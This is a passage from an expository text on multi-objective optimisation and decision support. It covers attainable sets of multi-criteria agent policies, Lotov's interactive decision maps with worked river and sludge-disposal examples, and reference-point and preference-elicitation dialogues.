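Other researchers have proved the rate for complete algorithms. Ararat, Ulus and Umer (2023), in *Convergence analysis of a norm minimization-based convex vector optimization algorithm*, study one that starts with an outer approximation and adds half-spaces until the error is below a chosen tolerance, which always takes finitely many steps. (*Adaptive Metrics for Norm-Minimization-Based Outer Approximation in Convex Vector Optimization* (2026) traces this family of methods back to Benson's algorithm for linear problems.) With Euclidean distance, the error after k steps is of order k^(−2/(m−1)). For other distance measures they could prove only a slower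 rate, but *Convergence Rates for ℓp Norm Minimization in Convex Vector Optimization* (2026) extends the faster one to all ℓp norms, which include the Euclidean norm. The choice of ℓp norm therefore doesn't affect the order of the error, although in goal programming the choice of distance could completely change the recommended decision.

*Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method* describes an older technique for linear models with few decision variables. The technique, due to Fourier, eliminates the decision variables from the model's inequalities until only relations among the criteria are left. For models with thousands of variables, Lotov's group combines it with optimisation to build a sequence of polytopes (flat-sided convex shapes). Once the computer has stored such a polytope, it can cut slices for display very quickly.

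### Agents that act step by step

An agent with 20 states and three actions in each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies, and infinitely many that randomise. To optimise over all of them, an analyst can work with visits instead of policies. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during one run. These numbers together make up the policy's occupancy measure. If every run starts in state s₀ and is sure to end, the best policy for weights w solves the linear program

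maximise Σ n(s, a) w·r(s, a), summing over all states s and actions a,

subject to n(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s in which the run has not ended,

Σₐ n(s, a) = [s = s₀] + Σ P(s | s′, a′) n(s′, a′), summing over all s′ and a′.

Here r(s, a) is the expected list of criterion values for taking a in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in s′ leads to s, and [s = s₀] is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The equation requires the agent to act in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. Any solution gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a) divided by the sum of n over all actions in s. A limit such as "at most 5 kWh on average" adds one linear constraint. The permitted values of n form a polytope and the criterion vector Σ n(s, a) r(s, a) is linear in n, so Y is a polytope too.

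In an example task with two decisions, the agent starts in s₀. Action a adds (2, 0) and leads to s₁. Action b adds (0, 1) and leads with equal probability to s₁ or to the end of the run. In s₁ the agent chooses between c, which adds (1, 0), and d, which adds (0, 2), and then the run ends. The constraints are n(a) + n(b) = 1 and n(c) + n(d) = n(a) + ½n(b), and the criterion vector is (2n(a) + n(c), n(b) + 2n(d)).

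The linear program gives one point of Y for each choice of weights. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, instead describe the whole set by working backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the set of all expected totals the agent can still collect from state s, and Q(s, a) the same set given that it takes action a first. At the end of a run V contains only the zero vector. Everywhere else,

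Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)), summing over the next states s′,

V(s) = ⋃ₚ Σₐ p(a) Q(s, a), taking the union over all probability distributions p on the actions.

Adding two sets means adding every member of one to every member of the other, and multiplying a set by a number means multiplying each of its members by that number. In the second equation, V(s) is the convex hull of the union of all the sets Q(s, a). The recursion requires that the agent never return to a state it has left. Any task with a fixed number of steps meets this condition if the state includes a clock.

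In the example the recursion goes as follows:

1. From s₁ the agent can get (1, 0), (0, 2) or any mixture, so V(s₁) is the segment between those two points.
2. Action a adds (2, 0) to this, so Q(s₀, a) is the segment from (3, 0) to (2, 2).
3. Action b adds (0, 1) and reaches s₁ only half the time. Halving V(s₁) and adding (0, 1) makes Q(s₀, b) the segment from (0.5, 1) to (0, 2).
4. V(s₀) is the convex hull of the two segments, a four-sided shape with corners (3, 0), (2, 2), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2).

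This V(s₀) is the attainable set Y. If more is better on both criteria, its frontier is the edge from (2, 2) to (3, 0).

The four corners belong to the four deterministic policies: a then c, a then d, b then c, and b then d. Dima and colleagues prove that, in general, V(s) is the convex hull of the vectors of deterministic, memoryless policies. In larger problems, many of these vectors lie inside the set instead of at its corners. The proof has three steps. First, every policy that uses memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and so the same vector. Second, a polytope is the convex hull of its corners, and each corner maximises some weighted sum. Third, maximising a weighted sum is an ordinary MDP with a scalar reward, which always has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy.

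This result lets an analyst trace Y with any planner built for scalar rewards. Each list of weights defines an ordinary planning problem, and the policy that solves it gives a point for the inner approximation and a half-space for the outer one. Because Y is a polytope with finitely many corners, finitely many optimisations would give it exactly, but a large MDP may have so many corners that only a good approximation is practical.

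The sets can also become complicated as the recursion moves backwards. Dima and colleagues therefore replace each set with a simplex, the convex hull of the vectors of m + 1 policies. For two criteria, the simplex is a triangle. In the example, the triangle with corners (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) covers two-thirds of Y and misses the region around (0.5, 1). The simplex is an inner approximation, so every vector in it is attainable. Calculating the vectors of the chosen policies takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

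However, the search for those policies starts from a goal the user has already named. It finds policies one at a time, each aimed at the side of the goal that is still uncovered, until the simplex contains the goal. In tests on random environments, the number of policies tried grew roughly in proportion to the number of criteria, though Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a limit. The method is efficient for steering an agent to a chosen point, but a supervisor who hasn't chosen one yet needs to see more of the attainable set than a single simplex.

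### What weighted sums cannot pick out

Weights are good for tracing Y, but they may not be able to express the supervisor's choice from it. In the two-decision task, the weights (2, 1) give a score of 6 to (3, 0), (2, 2) and every point between them. The linear program's objective reduces to 6n(a) + 2n(b), which doesn't include the choice between c and d. With slightly more weight on the first criterion, (3, 0) alone scores highest, and with slightly more on the second, (2, 2) does. If the supervisor wants (2.5, 1), no weights will single it out, so the agent has to receive the point itself as its goal.

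To find all the corners of the attainable set, the analyst must include negative weights. Hayes and colleagues define a convex coverage set using positive weights, which are enough if more of every criterion is better. In the example, positive weights find only (2, 2) and (3, 0). But if the first criterion is a room temperature, the supervisor may prefer (1, 1.5), which is attainable but is not a mixture of those two points.

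Weighted sums can also miss points on the frontier, whatever the weights, when the attainable set has a dent. Suppose a robot takes boxes of medicine to two clinics and has three policies, whose values for the two clinics are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights w and 1 − w, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4), even though neither of the other policies dominates it. On a graph, (4, 4) can never score best because it lies below the straight line joining the other two points.

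If the robot may choose by tossing a coin, the dent disappears, because an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both criteria. But randomising isn't always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines, and that nobody should consider a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake, however good its other outcomes. Without randomising, the clinic robot's attainable set is three separate points. Many engineering problems with nonlinear models also have dents, and averaging two designs isn't possible for a factory that will be built only once.

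The Feasible Goals Method covers non-convex sets with collections of small boxes. This takes so much computing time that it is practical only for models with few variables. It's therefore worth checking first whether the Edgeworth-Pareto hull is convex even though Y isn't. The hull fills in dents on the dominated side, and if those are the only dents, the faster methods still give the right frontier.

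For larger problems, Lotov describes approximating the hull with a cloud of points. A program collects good criterion vectors by random search followed by local optimisation, and the approximation consists of those vectors together with everything worse than at least one of them. The Tchebycheff function is a suitable objective for the local optimisation, in place of a weighted sum. Apart from a small correction term, it is the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which combines the best attainable value of each criterion. For the clinics, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for (10, 0) and (0, 10) but 6 for (4, 4), so minimising it finds the policy at (4, 4), which no weighted sum selects.

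A cloud of points has no outer approximation to compare it with, so Lotov estimates its quality by sampling. The program draws random decisions and counts the share whose vectors the approximation already covers. With 600 draws, the true share is at most 0.05 below the observed one, with 95 percent reliability. This works poorly when only a tiny part of the decision space leads to good results. If one decision in 10,000 would improve on the cloud, 600 draws have a 94 percent chance of missing all such decisions, which makes a rough approximation look complete. Lotov therefore improves each sampled decision by local optimisation before checking whether the approximation covers it. In experiments with four or five criteria and hundreds of decision variables, this version distinguished good approximations from bad ones.

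It takes less computation to show the supervisor the convex hull of the attainable set, even when the set itself isn't convex, as the related Reasonable Goals Method does. A goal chosen from the hull may be unattainable. *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method* describes such a goal as fairly close to the attainable set, but that isn't guaranteed. If the clinic robot had only its first two policies and couldn't randomise, a supervisor could pick (5, 5) from the hull and get a robot that never visits one of the clinics.

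### Averages and single runs

The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) looks better than (4, 4) only on average, because on any given day one clinic gets ten boxes and the other gets none. Suppose the supervisor's utility is the number of boxes at the worse-supplied clinic. The coin toss scores 5 if we apply this utility to the average deliveries, but 0 if we apply it to each day's deliveries. The third policy, (4, 4), scores 4 either way.

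These two ways of applying a utility function u have standard names. Let R be the vector of totals from a single run, which varies by chance. The scalarised expected return is the utility of the expected vector, u(E[R]). The expected scalarised return is the expected utility of a single run, E[u(R)]. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies differently. Which one is right depends on how people experience the results. If the medicine keeps and each clinic has a storeroom, only the averages matter (apart from unlucky streaks), but if the medicine spoils overnight, each day counts separately.

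The difference between the utility of average returns and the expected utility of a single run can matter even if the agent itself never randomises. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two gambles under the utility u = y₁² + y₂². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) otherwise. The utility of the average returns is 18 for the first gamble and about 12 for the second, but the expected utility of a single run is 19 for the first and 19.4 for the second, so the preference reverses. They also compare a power plant whose emissions have to stay below a yearly limit, where averages are suitable, with one that pays a fine for every day above a daily limit, where single runs are.

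The supervisor partly decides what counts as a run. If the clinics restock once a fortnight, a run can be a fortnight, and the robot can serve the clinics on alternate days. It then delivers exactly 70 boxes to each, whereas the (4, 4) policy delivers 56. Alternating gives the same averages as tossing a coin and avoids the risk of an uneven split, such as nine heads in fourteen tosses, but the robot must remember which clinic it served the day before.

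Which set the analyst should compute depends on how the supervisor judges results and whether the agent may randomise. For utilities that increase with every criterion, the options are:

| How the supervisor judges results | Randomising | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | One policy for each corner of the frontier (a convex coverage set) |
| Utility of the expected vector | Allowed | The same policies, to be mixed as needed |
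| Utility of the expected vector | Not allowed | The Pareto frontier of deterministic policies, including those that depend on results so far |
| Expected utility of each run | Makes no difference | The distribution of single-run results for each policy |

The first three rows follow the classification by Hayes and colleagues. A criterion whose best value is intermediate still requires the whole attainable set.

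Randomising makes no difference in the last row because the coin's expected utility is an average of the policies' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Expected vectors are not enough in this row, since two policies with the same averages can produce very different days. When the 2021 practical guide appeared, nobody had defined a coverage set for this case. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* proposes one based on first-order stochastic dominance. For a single criterion, one policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every possible threshold. The set keeps the policies that no other policy dominates under a version of this definition for several criteria. For the clinics, it includes (4, 4). An algorithm in the same paper learned the set in two test problems, but each run in those problems consists of a single choice, which is much easier than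 an MDP with many steps.

With many steps, the backward recursion can't handle a utility of this kind directly, because the agent's best next action depends on what it has already collected. A clinic with no boxes needs the next one more than a clinic with six. The analyst can fix this by including the running totals in the state, though this adds many more states. The utility of each run can then be a separate criterion, which the agent receives at the end. With the smaller number of boxes as a third criterion, the policies have the vectors (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (4, 4, 4), and tossing a coin between the first two gives (5, 5, 0). The coin no longer dominates the third policy, and a supervisor who looks at the set can see that the coin delivers one more box per clinic on average but leaves one clinic short for the day every time.

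## Showing the set on decision maps and picking a goal

A computer stores a five-criterion hull as a long list of inequalities, which few supervisors could make sense of. The Feasible Goals Method turns the list into pictures with Interactive Decision Maps, a display technique that replaced the printed albums of curves that Lotov's group used until the end of the 1980s. The procedure has six steps:

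1. The computer approximates the Edgeworth-Pareto hull for all the criteria together.
2. The supervisor puts two criteria on the axes, and the computer cuts a flat slice through the hull.
3. The computer cuts more slices for different limits on a third criterion and lays them over one another in different colours. This picture is a decision map.
4. Any further criteria get sliders, and moving a slider redraws the map for a new limit.
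5. The supervisor clicks on the preferred point.
6. The computer finds a decision that produces the results at that point, or very nearly.

Write u and v for the criteria on the axes and z for the list of all the others. The slice for the limits z* is

G(z*) = { (u, v) : (u, v, z*) lies in the hull }.

Since the hull includes everything worse than an attainable vector, a pair (u, v) is in the slice exactly when some decision does at least as well on both axes and keeps every other criterion within its limit. Loosening a limit can add pairs but never removes any, so the slices are nested, and their frontiers may touch but can't cross, like contour lines on a map. Lotov, Chernykh and colleagues, in *Interactive Decision Maps, with an Example Illustrating Ocean Waste Management Decisions*, describe decision maps as a well-known but rarely used tool. Older decision maps held the third criterion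 at an exact value instead of setting a limit on it.

The first step, approximating the hull, takes 99 percent of the work and needs no human attention. The computer does it in advance, so everything else is quick. A supervisor with four or more criteria may look at hundreds of maps, and if the computer had to solve a new series of optimisation problems for each curve, every movement of a slider could mean a long wait. *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method* describes a web version in which a server approximates the hull and sends it to the user's browser, which draws the maps. The browser sends back only the chosen goal, and the server returns a decision within seconds or minutes. The hull has to be approximated again if the user adds a criterion or corrects the model, but not if they swap the axes.

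### The lake example

Lotov's group has taught the method for decades with a model of a river that runs through farmland into a lake and then to the sea. Farmers can grow more grain with irrigation and fertiliser. Upstream of the lake, irrigation lowers the lake's level and some fertiliser washes into it. Farms downstream affect the lake indirectly, because a dam may have to release more water to keep the river mouth clean enough. A decision specifies how much land in each of the two zones to farm with each of nine methods, and how much water to release.

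The three criteria are grain production (as a percentage of the maximum), the lake level (as a percentage of the range between its lowest and highest values) and the added pollution in the lake (in milligrams per litre). The model is linear, so the attainable set is convex and the polytope methods work. The model began as a study of south-western Skåne in Sweden, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in the early 1980s. Lotov's group later altered it to sharpen the conflict between farming and the environment, so its numbers don't describe an actual lake.

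On the main map, grain production is on the horizontal axis, the lake level is on the vertical axis, and each curve shows a different pollution limit. The innermost curve allows no added pollution. Along it, the lake can stay full until production reaches about 20 percent. After that the level falls, slowly at first and then steeply, until production peaks a little below 60 percent with the lake at its lowest. The last small gain in production lowers the lake by about 30 points, so hardly anyone would choose the end of that curve.

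The curves for looser pollution limits lie farther out. Where the lake is high, though, the curves almost coincide, so allowing much more pollution would produce hardly any more grain. This is probably because the intensive farming methods need a lot of water as well as fertiliser, so keeping the lake full already rules them out.

The supervisor can click on several points and compare the decisions behind them.

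| | Balanced goal | Farmers' goal | Environmentalists' goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (%) | 76.8 | 100 | 21.4 |
| Lake level (%) | 44.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Added pollution (mg/l) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Release through the dam (m³/s) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Moving from the balanced goal to maximum production doubles fertiliser use in the upper zone but raises the grain harvest per hectare there by only a third. It also lowers the lake to its minimum and doubles the added pollution. Under the environmentalists' goal, farmers use no fertiliser or irrigation anywhere and farm every field by the least intensive method. A fourth goal, on the zero-pollution curve, suits people who insist on clean water but would accept a lower lake. It leaves farming in the lower zone almost the same as under the balanced goal and bans fertiliser in the upper zone, where the lake's pollution comes from.

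Putting different criteria on the axes adds no information but can make a particular choice much easier. Suppose the supervisor has decided on 92.2 percent of maximum production. With pollution and lake level on the axes, the remaining options lie along a single curve. They include a lake level of 40 percent with the maximum pollution of 13.8 mg/l, 30 percent with 11 mg/l, and 0 percent with 9.3 mg/l. Giving up the first 10 points of lake level cuts pollution by 2.8 mg/l, but giving up the other 30 cuts it by only another 1.7 mg/l. A supervisor who cares about both would probably choose a point near the middle option, without stating how many points of lake level they would give up to cut pollution by 1 mg/l.

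### Reading gaps and kinks

The distance between neighbouring curves shows how much a change in the third criterion affects what is attainable in the other two. If the curves are close together, the supervisor has to give up a lot of the third criterion for a small improvement in the others. Distances can be compared this way only if the limits on the third criterion are equally spaced, because a larger step between limits would itself widen the gap.

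Lotov and Chernykh's group used the gaps between curves to re-examine where New York and its neighbours should dump sewage sludge. Barges could take it to sites 12, 60 or 106 miles out, and the criteria were total cost, pollution at an inshore monitoring station and pollution at an offshore one. The curves for $10.1 million and $15 million are farther apart than those for $15 million and $20 million, so the first extra $4.9 million reduces pollution more than the next $5 million.

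Another map, with cost and inshore pollution on the axes, has curves for different levels of offshore pollution. Once offshore pollution exceeds 46 percent of its reference value, allowing more of it barely moves the curve. The curves also have sharp kinks, where the exchange rate between cost and inshore pollution changes suddenly, and these are natural places to look for a goal. One promising point combines a cost of $30 million with 17.5 percent inshore and 46 percent offshore pollution. The computer's decision for that point is to take all the sludge to the 60-mile site. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already ordered a move to the 106-mile site in 1985, so this was only an analytical exercise.

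### From a click to a decision

The map only approximates the attainable set, so the point the supervisor clicks is usually slightly off the set's true boundary. If the point lies just outside the set, a search for an exact match fails because no decision produces those results. If it lies just inside, an exact match misses a possible improvement. With exact matching, a tiny change in the goal can also require a very different decision.

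Lotov's group therefore treats the clicked point y* as a reference point, in Wierzbicki's sense of a wish from which the computer finds a nearby efficient solution. When every criterion is to be minimised, the program is

maximise minᵢ (y*ᵢ − yᵢ) + Σᵢ εᵢ (y*ᵢ − yᵢ) over all attainable y,

where the εᵢ are small positive numbers. The difference y*ᵢ − yᵢ is the margin by which a decision beats the goal on criterion i, and it is negative if the decision falls short. The first term is the smallest margin, so maximising it improves whichever criterion is doing worst relative to the goal. For a criterion to be maximised, the margin is yᵢ − y*ᵢ instead.

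Suppose there are two costs and the frontier is the line y₁ + y₂ = 8. If the user clicks on (3.9, 3.9), which is slightly below what is attainable, the program returns (4, 4), where each cost is 0.1 higher. If the user clicks on (4.2, 4.1), which can be improved on, the program returns (4.05, 3.95), where each cost is 0.15 lower.

The second term breaks ties. In Ogryczak and Lahoda's example of the unattainable goal (0, 3), both (1, 2) and (1, 3) have a smallest margin of −1. With both εs at 0.01, (1, 2) scores −1 and (1, 3) scores −1.01, so the program picks (1, 2), the better of the two.

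In a linear model, the calculation is a linear program. The analyst replaces the minimum with a new variable t, requires t ≤ y*ᵢ − yᵢ for every i, and maximises t plus the small second term.

Every point of the exact hull is matched or beaten by some attainable vector, so with an exact map, clicking any point in the hull leads to a decision at least as good as that point on every criterion, apart from a negligible effect of the second term. If the map overstates what is attainable by up to δ on each criterion, the decision can miss the goal by roughly δ. This calculation compares margins in tonnes directly with margins in milligrams, but the units hardly matter because the margins are tiny when the goal is close to the frontier. If the map were badly wrong, the margins would be large and the choice of units would affect the result, as it does in goal programming.

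In *MIKE11 and Interactive Decision Maps*, Lotov, Bourmistrova and colleagues give an example from a model of the Oka, a large tributary of the Volga. They clicked on a goal with a cost of $319 million, oil pollution at 1.71 and nitrates at 2.2 (in relative units), and the computed plan was slightly better than the goal.

### When the attainable set has dents

When the attainable set is non-convex, the curves on an exact map can be too irregular for most people to read easily. The Reasonable Goals Method instead maps the set's convex hull and, as usual, adds all points worse than those in the hull. The resulting curves are as easy to read as those on the lake map. A goal picked from the hull may be unattainable, so the computer returns a short list of attainable options instead of one decision.

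Lotov, Bushenkov and colleagues give the rule for making the list in *Internet, GIS, and Interactive Decision Maps*. If some options are at least as good as the goal on every criterion, the computer returns those. Otherwise, wherever an option exceeds the goal on a criterion, the computer lowers that value to the goal's level. It then discards every option whose adjusted vector is dominated by another and returns the rest with their original values. The rule assumes that meeting the goal on all the criteria matters more to the supervisor than exceeding it on one.

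For example, the robot that carries medicine to two clinics might have four policies, (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (7, 2), and not be allowed to randomise between them. The supervisor clicks on (5, 5), which lies on the frontier of the convex hull. The adjustment lowers every value above five to five, so the policies become (5, 0), (0, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 2). Because (5, 2) dominates (5, 0), the computer drops (10, 0) and returns the other three policies. No policy dominates (10, 0) in the original values, but its extra boxes for the first clinic don't count because the supervisor asked for only five. The supervisor still has to notice that (0, 10) leaves the first clinic with nothing.

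In a larger example, a doctor is choosing where to practise in rural Idaho from 47 health service areas, using five criteria that include population, time on call and the local need for doctors. The goal combines a population of 111,755 with one hour a week on call, which no area satisfies. The computer returns four areas, and only Nampa comes close. Nampa requires 1.29 hours a week on call, while St. Maries requires 0.92 but has far fewer people. Lotov and Bushenkov's group reports that the computer usually returns around twenty options when there are several thousand to choose from and about five criteria. A person can examine a list of that length by hand, though the length depends on the shape of the set.

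### Too many criteria, or no clear direction

A decision map shows three criteria, and sliders can add more, but people may not be able to take them all in. Five criteria require two sliders. If each slider has five useful positions, there are 25 maps, which fit on a screen as a grid. Seven criteria require four sliders, which produce 625 maps, and swapping the axes produces more. The software can also animate a map by moving one slider automatically, but then the supervisor has to remember the earlier frames.

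Lotov's group supports its limit of seven criteria by mentioning a psychological theory that people can handle about seven objects at once. This is weak support, because keeping seven items in mind is much easier than understanding how seven quantities constrain one another.

Evidence from users is limited. Efremov, Rios Insua and Lotov, in *A framework for participatory decision support using Pareto frontier visualization*, asked people without technical training to choose a London hostel using five criteria. About two-thirds considered only the price and the distance from the centre. This suggests that displaying a criterion won't make people use it, but it doesn't prove that five criteria were too many, because these people may not have cared about the other three. It seems sensible to settle the easy limits first, such as a maximum price, and keep the map for the three or so criteria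 that are hard to trade off.

Another objection is that the hull hides dominated points, which makes sense only if, for each criterion, more is always better or less is always better. The lake example avoids this problem because irrigation and extra releases can only lower the lake from its normal level, so a higher level is always better, whereas the level of a reservoir that can flood may also be too high.

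One answer is a partial hull, which *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method* describes as using a direction of improvement for only one criterion. If that criterion is cost, the analyst can show it with the colours and put the water level on an axis. A larger budget still only adds possibilities, so the slices stay nested, and the supervisor can see both edges of the range of water levels. The program for the click must also change, since it would otherwise keep pushing the water level in one direction. Replacing the water level's margin with −|y*ᵢ − yᵢ| makes any departure from the goal count against a decision.

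If no criterion has a preferred direction, the analyst can slice the attainable set itself. These slices needn't be nested, so their edges may cross. It's therefore better to show them one at a time.

### Use in the field

In the 2001 book's third chapter, *Real-life applications of the FGM/IDM technique*, Lotov and his co-authors set their own test for whether a method is in real use: people must have mastered it and applied it for a fairly long time independently of its developers. This test excludes demonstrations that nobody took up, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting decisions were better.

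Officials at the Soviet State Planning Agency had a 15-year model of the economy with 17 industries, and at first they set goals for it without seeing what was attainable. The goals were usually out of reach, and the nearest attainable results were so far from them that the officials gave up on the system, apparently because it made them look incompetent. In 1982 the agency hired two of the book's authors, who printed an album of trade-off curves, and the officials used it for more than three years. Ilya Matlin, who developed the model, told the authors that the album was in heavy use and showed them how dirty and crumpled it had become. This is decent evidence that the album was used, but not that it improved the plans.

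Russian water engineers also used the method to plan wastewater treatment. They had been looking for the cheapest plan that met every pollution standard, but often no plan did, and any that did tended to be too expensive. The engineers then crossed out projects using their own judgement, and critics attacked the resulting plans as inefficient. In the 1990s a state institute commissioned a system with decision maps for cost and four pollution indices, and its engineers used it for several years. On one map, the cheapest plan cost 18 million roubles and could lower an index of general pollution only to about 14.6, when the desired value was 1. Spending 24 million could lower it to 13.4. The engineers could see that they had no hope of meeting the standard soon and look for a worthwhile improvement instead.

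A later system covered the Oka River. The map software needs a simple linear model, which the developers built from a detailed river simulator called MIKE11. For each pollutant and stretch of river, they ran the simulator three times to measure the separate effects of pollution from upstream, the left bank and the right bank. A fourth run with all three sources matched the sum of these effects exactly, confirming that the linear model reproduces the simulator's results. This check did not test whether the simulator matches the real river.

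According to the Oka model, reducing oil pollution from 3.4 to its minimum of 0.83 would cost $2.876 billion, but $190 million would bring it down to 1.78. About 7 percent of the money would achieve 63 percent of the possible reduction, while the last $700 million or so would achieve only 0.02. In a demonstration of negotiations between the Moscow and Nizhny Novgorod regions, which used plausible but invented data, Lotov and colleagues picked a goal with a total cost of $150 million. In the computed plan, more than half of the money went to other regions. The map hadn't shown this, which is a good reason to inspect the decision before accepting the goal.

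Claims about public use of the maps go further than the evidence. Lotov and colleagues hoped that ordinary internet users would explore public problems for themselves, without officials or journalists choosing the options for them. They put a demonstration online in 1996 and considered the method simple enough for any computer-literate person. Marto, Bushenkov and colleagues later built a system that runs the calculations on a dedicated server (*A Web-Based Approach for Visualizing Interactive Decision Maps*, 2021). They report that it avoids slow communication and makes collaboration easier, since people can compare several problems in different browser windows. Faster software removes one obstacle to public use, but people must also understand the maps.

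Efremov and colleagues tested that. In their first trial, staff at a university department used the maps to divide up a budget with three criteria. All of them reported managing the task, which took about 15 minutes on average. Some had arrived determined to put one criterion first but changed their minds when they saw what they would give up on the others. The hostel trial was harder. Its participants, fewer than 36 in all, included athletes, musicians and first-year students. All the athletes needed an instructor, and a third of the students reported difficulties. Overall, about 20 percent of the people without a mathematical or technical background couldn't use the maps without help. That is a respectable result for displaying five-dimensional trade-offs, but it falls short of the claim that "any computer-literate person" can use the maps.

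When several people pick different goals, Efremov and colleagues suggest averaging the goals and then improving the average until it reaches the frontier. Suppose three people choose (20, 2), (40, 5) and (50, 9) for the delivery robot, in parcels and kWh. The average is about 36.7 parcels for 5.3 kWh, which is attainable but wasteful. Improving both criteria by equal amounts gives about 37.4 parcels for 4.6 kWh. If energy is measured in units of 100 watt-hours instead, the same rule gives 40 parcels for 5 kWh. The units matter again because the average is not close to the frontier, so the group should agree on units before anyone picks a goal.

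Another approach is to infer a weighted sum from each person's goal and add up the sums, but this can be very unfair. In one of Efremov and colleagues' examples, a single person keeps the result at a kink in the frontier, no matter how many others choose a different point.

The last trial compared the results of a formula for combining goals with the decisions of groups of applied mathematics students. For the fifth-year students, who really were planning a trip to London, the formula's result was very close to the hostel they voted for. The match was weaker for the younger groups, whose preferences changed over time. The formula gave different results for different groups, but after discussion every group chose the same hostel.

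## Finding a goal by dialogue, and how well people choose

The supervisor can't use a decision map until the whole hull has been computed. If an agent takes a night to learn one policy, 100 points take more than three months, and the supervisor may care about only a handful of them. In other cases the set exists but is too large to view. For *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam on control settings for a busy traffic area. After they removed the dominated settings, 75 remained, judged on 11 criteria. A decision map can show only three criteria at once, so the supervisor would need sliders for the other eight.

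The alternative is an interactive method, or dialogue. If the set of policies already exists, the program only has to search it. If it doesn't, the supervisor's reaction to one policy determines which policy the agent learns next. The agent never learns most of the others, which saves a lot of computing, but the supervisor has to wait between questions, possibly overnight.

### Naming and revising a goal

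Wierzbicki's reference points work well in a dialogue because the supervisor may name a goal that is out of reach:

1. The supervisor names a desired level for every criterion.
2. The program finds an efficient solution near that goal, using the same formula that turns a click on a decision map into a decision.
3. The supervisor accepts the solution or names a new goal.

In the earlier delivery robot example, the supervisor asks for 50 parcels at 4 kWh, which the robot can't attain. If the program measures each criterion as a share of its range (50 parcels and 9 kWh), it returns about 41 parcels at 5.6 kWh. The supervisor sees that the two goals conflict, decides that parcels matter more, and asks for 48 parcels at 7 kWh. The program returns 46 parcels at 7.4 kWh, and the supervisor accepts. This dialogue took two optimisations, compared with seven for tracing the robot's whole frontier.

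The supervisor can contradict an earlier answer without doing any harm, because the program keeps no model of their preferences. For the same reason, the program can't detect when the supervisor has found the best solution, so a supervisor who gets bored and stops after two rounds may miss something much better. Naming a level for each criterion also becomes tedious when there are ten.

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes Vamplew and colleagues' version for learning agents. The user moves a target point during training, and the agent steers its average reward towards that point. The method needed a lot of memory and sometimes failed to reach an optimal policy when the user strongly favoured one objective.

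### Saying what may get worse

The supervisor can also start from an existing solution and say what is wrong with it, instead of naming levels. In NIMBUS, a method by Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä, the supervisor sorts the criteria into those that should improve, those that are fine as they are and those that may get worse, setting limits where needed. If the solution is already on the frontier, improving one criterion means letting at least one other get worse.

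Write y⁰ for the current vector and Rᵢ for the range of criterion i, with higher values better. A simple version of the calculation is

maximise minᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ⁰) / Rᵢ over the criteria that should improve,

subject to yⱼ ≥ yⱼ⁰ for each criterion that should stay as it is and yₖ ≥ bₖ for each that may fall to a limit bₖ.

From the town-centre round (40, 5), the robot's supervisor might ask for more parcels and allow up to 7 kWh. The program returns 45 parcels at 7 kWh. If that is too much energy for five extra parcels, the supervisor can ask for less energy and allow deliveries to fall to 42, which gives 42 parcels at 5.8 kWh. With 11 criteria, the supervisor can change two and keep the other nine at their current levels. However, each criterion kept at its current level is a hard constraint, and nine such constraints may leave almost no room for improvement.

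Pareto navigation is similar but uses sliders. The supervisor drags one criterion to a better value and watches the others change. To update them instantly, the program usually mixes solutions it computed beforehand. This works for the delivery robot, but not for the clinic robot if it isn't allowed to randomise.

Discussing separate criteria also helps explain disagreements. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner may think the robot overestimates that chance, which calls for better estimates, or that a harmless bump is acceptable, which calls for a different trade-off. With a scalar reward, the robot could explain its choice only by saying that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451.

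### Comparing and ranking options

Many people who can't put a number on their preferences can still say which of two options they like better, and the program then has to infer the numbers from their answers. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor values each kWh at a fixed but unknown number of parcels, p. As before, preferring (40, 5) to (50, 9) means p is above 2.5, and preferring (40, 5) to (20, 2) means p is below about 6.7. These two answers are enough to identify the town-centre round as the best, even though they don't determine p exactly.

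That reasoning fails if one answer is a mistake. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) instead keep a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and update it after each comparison. Suppose the program initially gives p an even chance of being above 2.5 and assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. If the supervisor chooses the town centre over the suburbs, that probability rises to 90 percent. A second, independent answer in the same direction raises it to about 99 percent.

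A single price can't describe a supervisor who cares a lot about the first 30 parcels and little about the rest. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty for every criterion vector. It assumes that a person prefers v₁ to v₂ when

u(v₁) + ε₁ > u(v₂) + ε₂,

where u is the person's true utility and the εs are random errors. The dialogue runs as follows:

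1. The supervisor compares two solutions.
2. The program updates its estimate of u.
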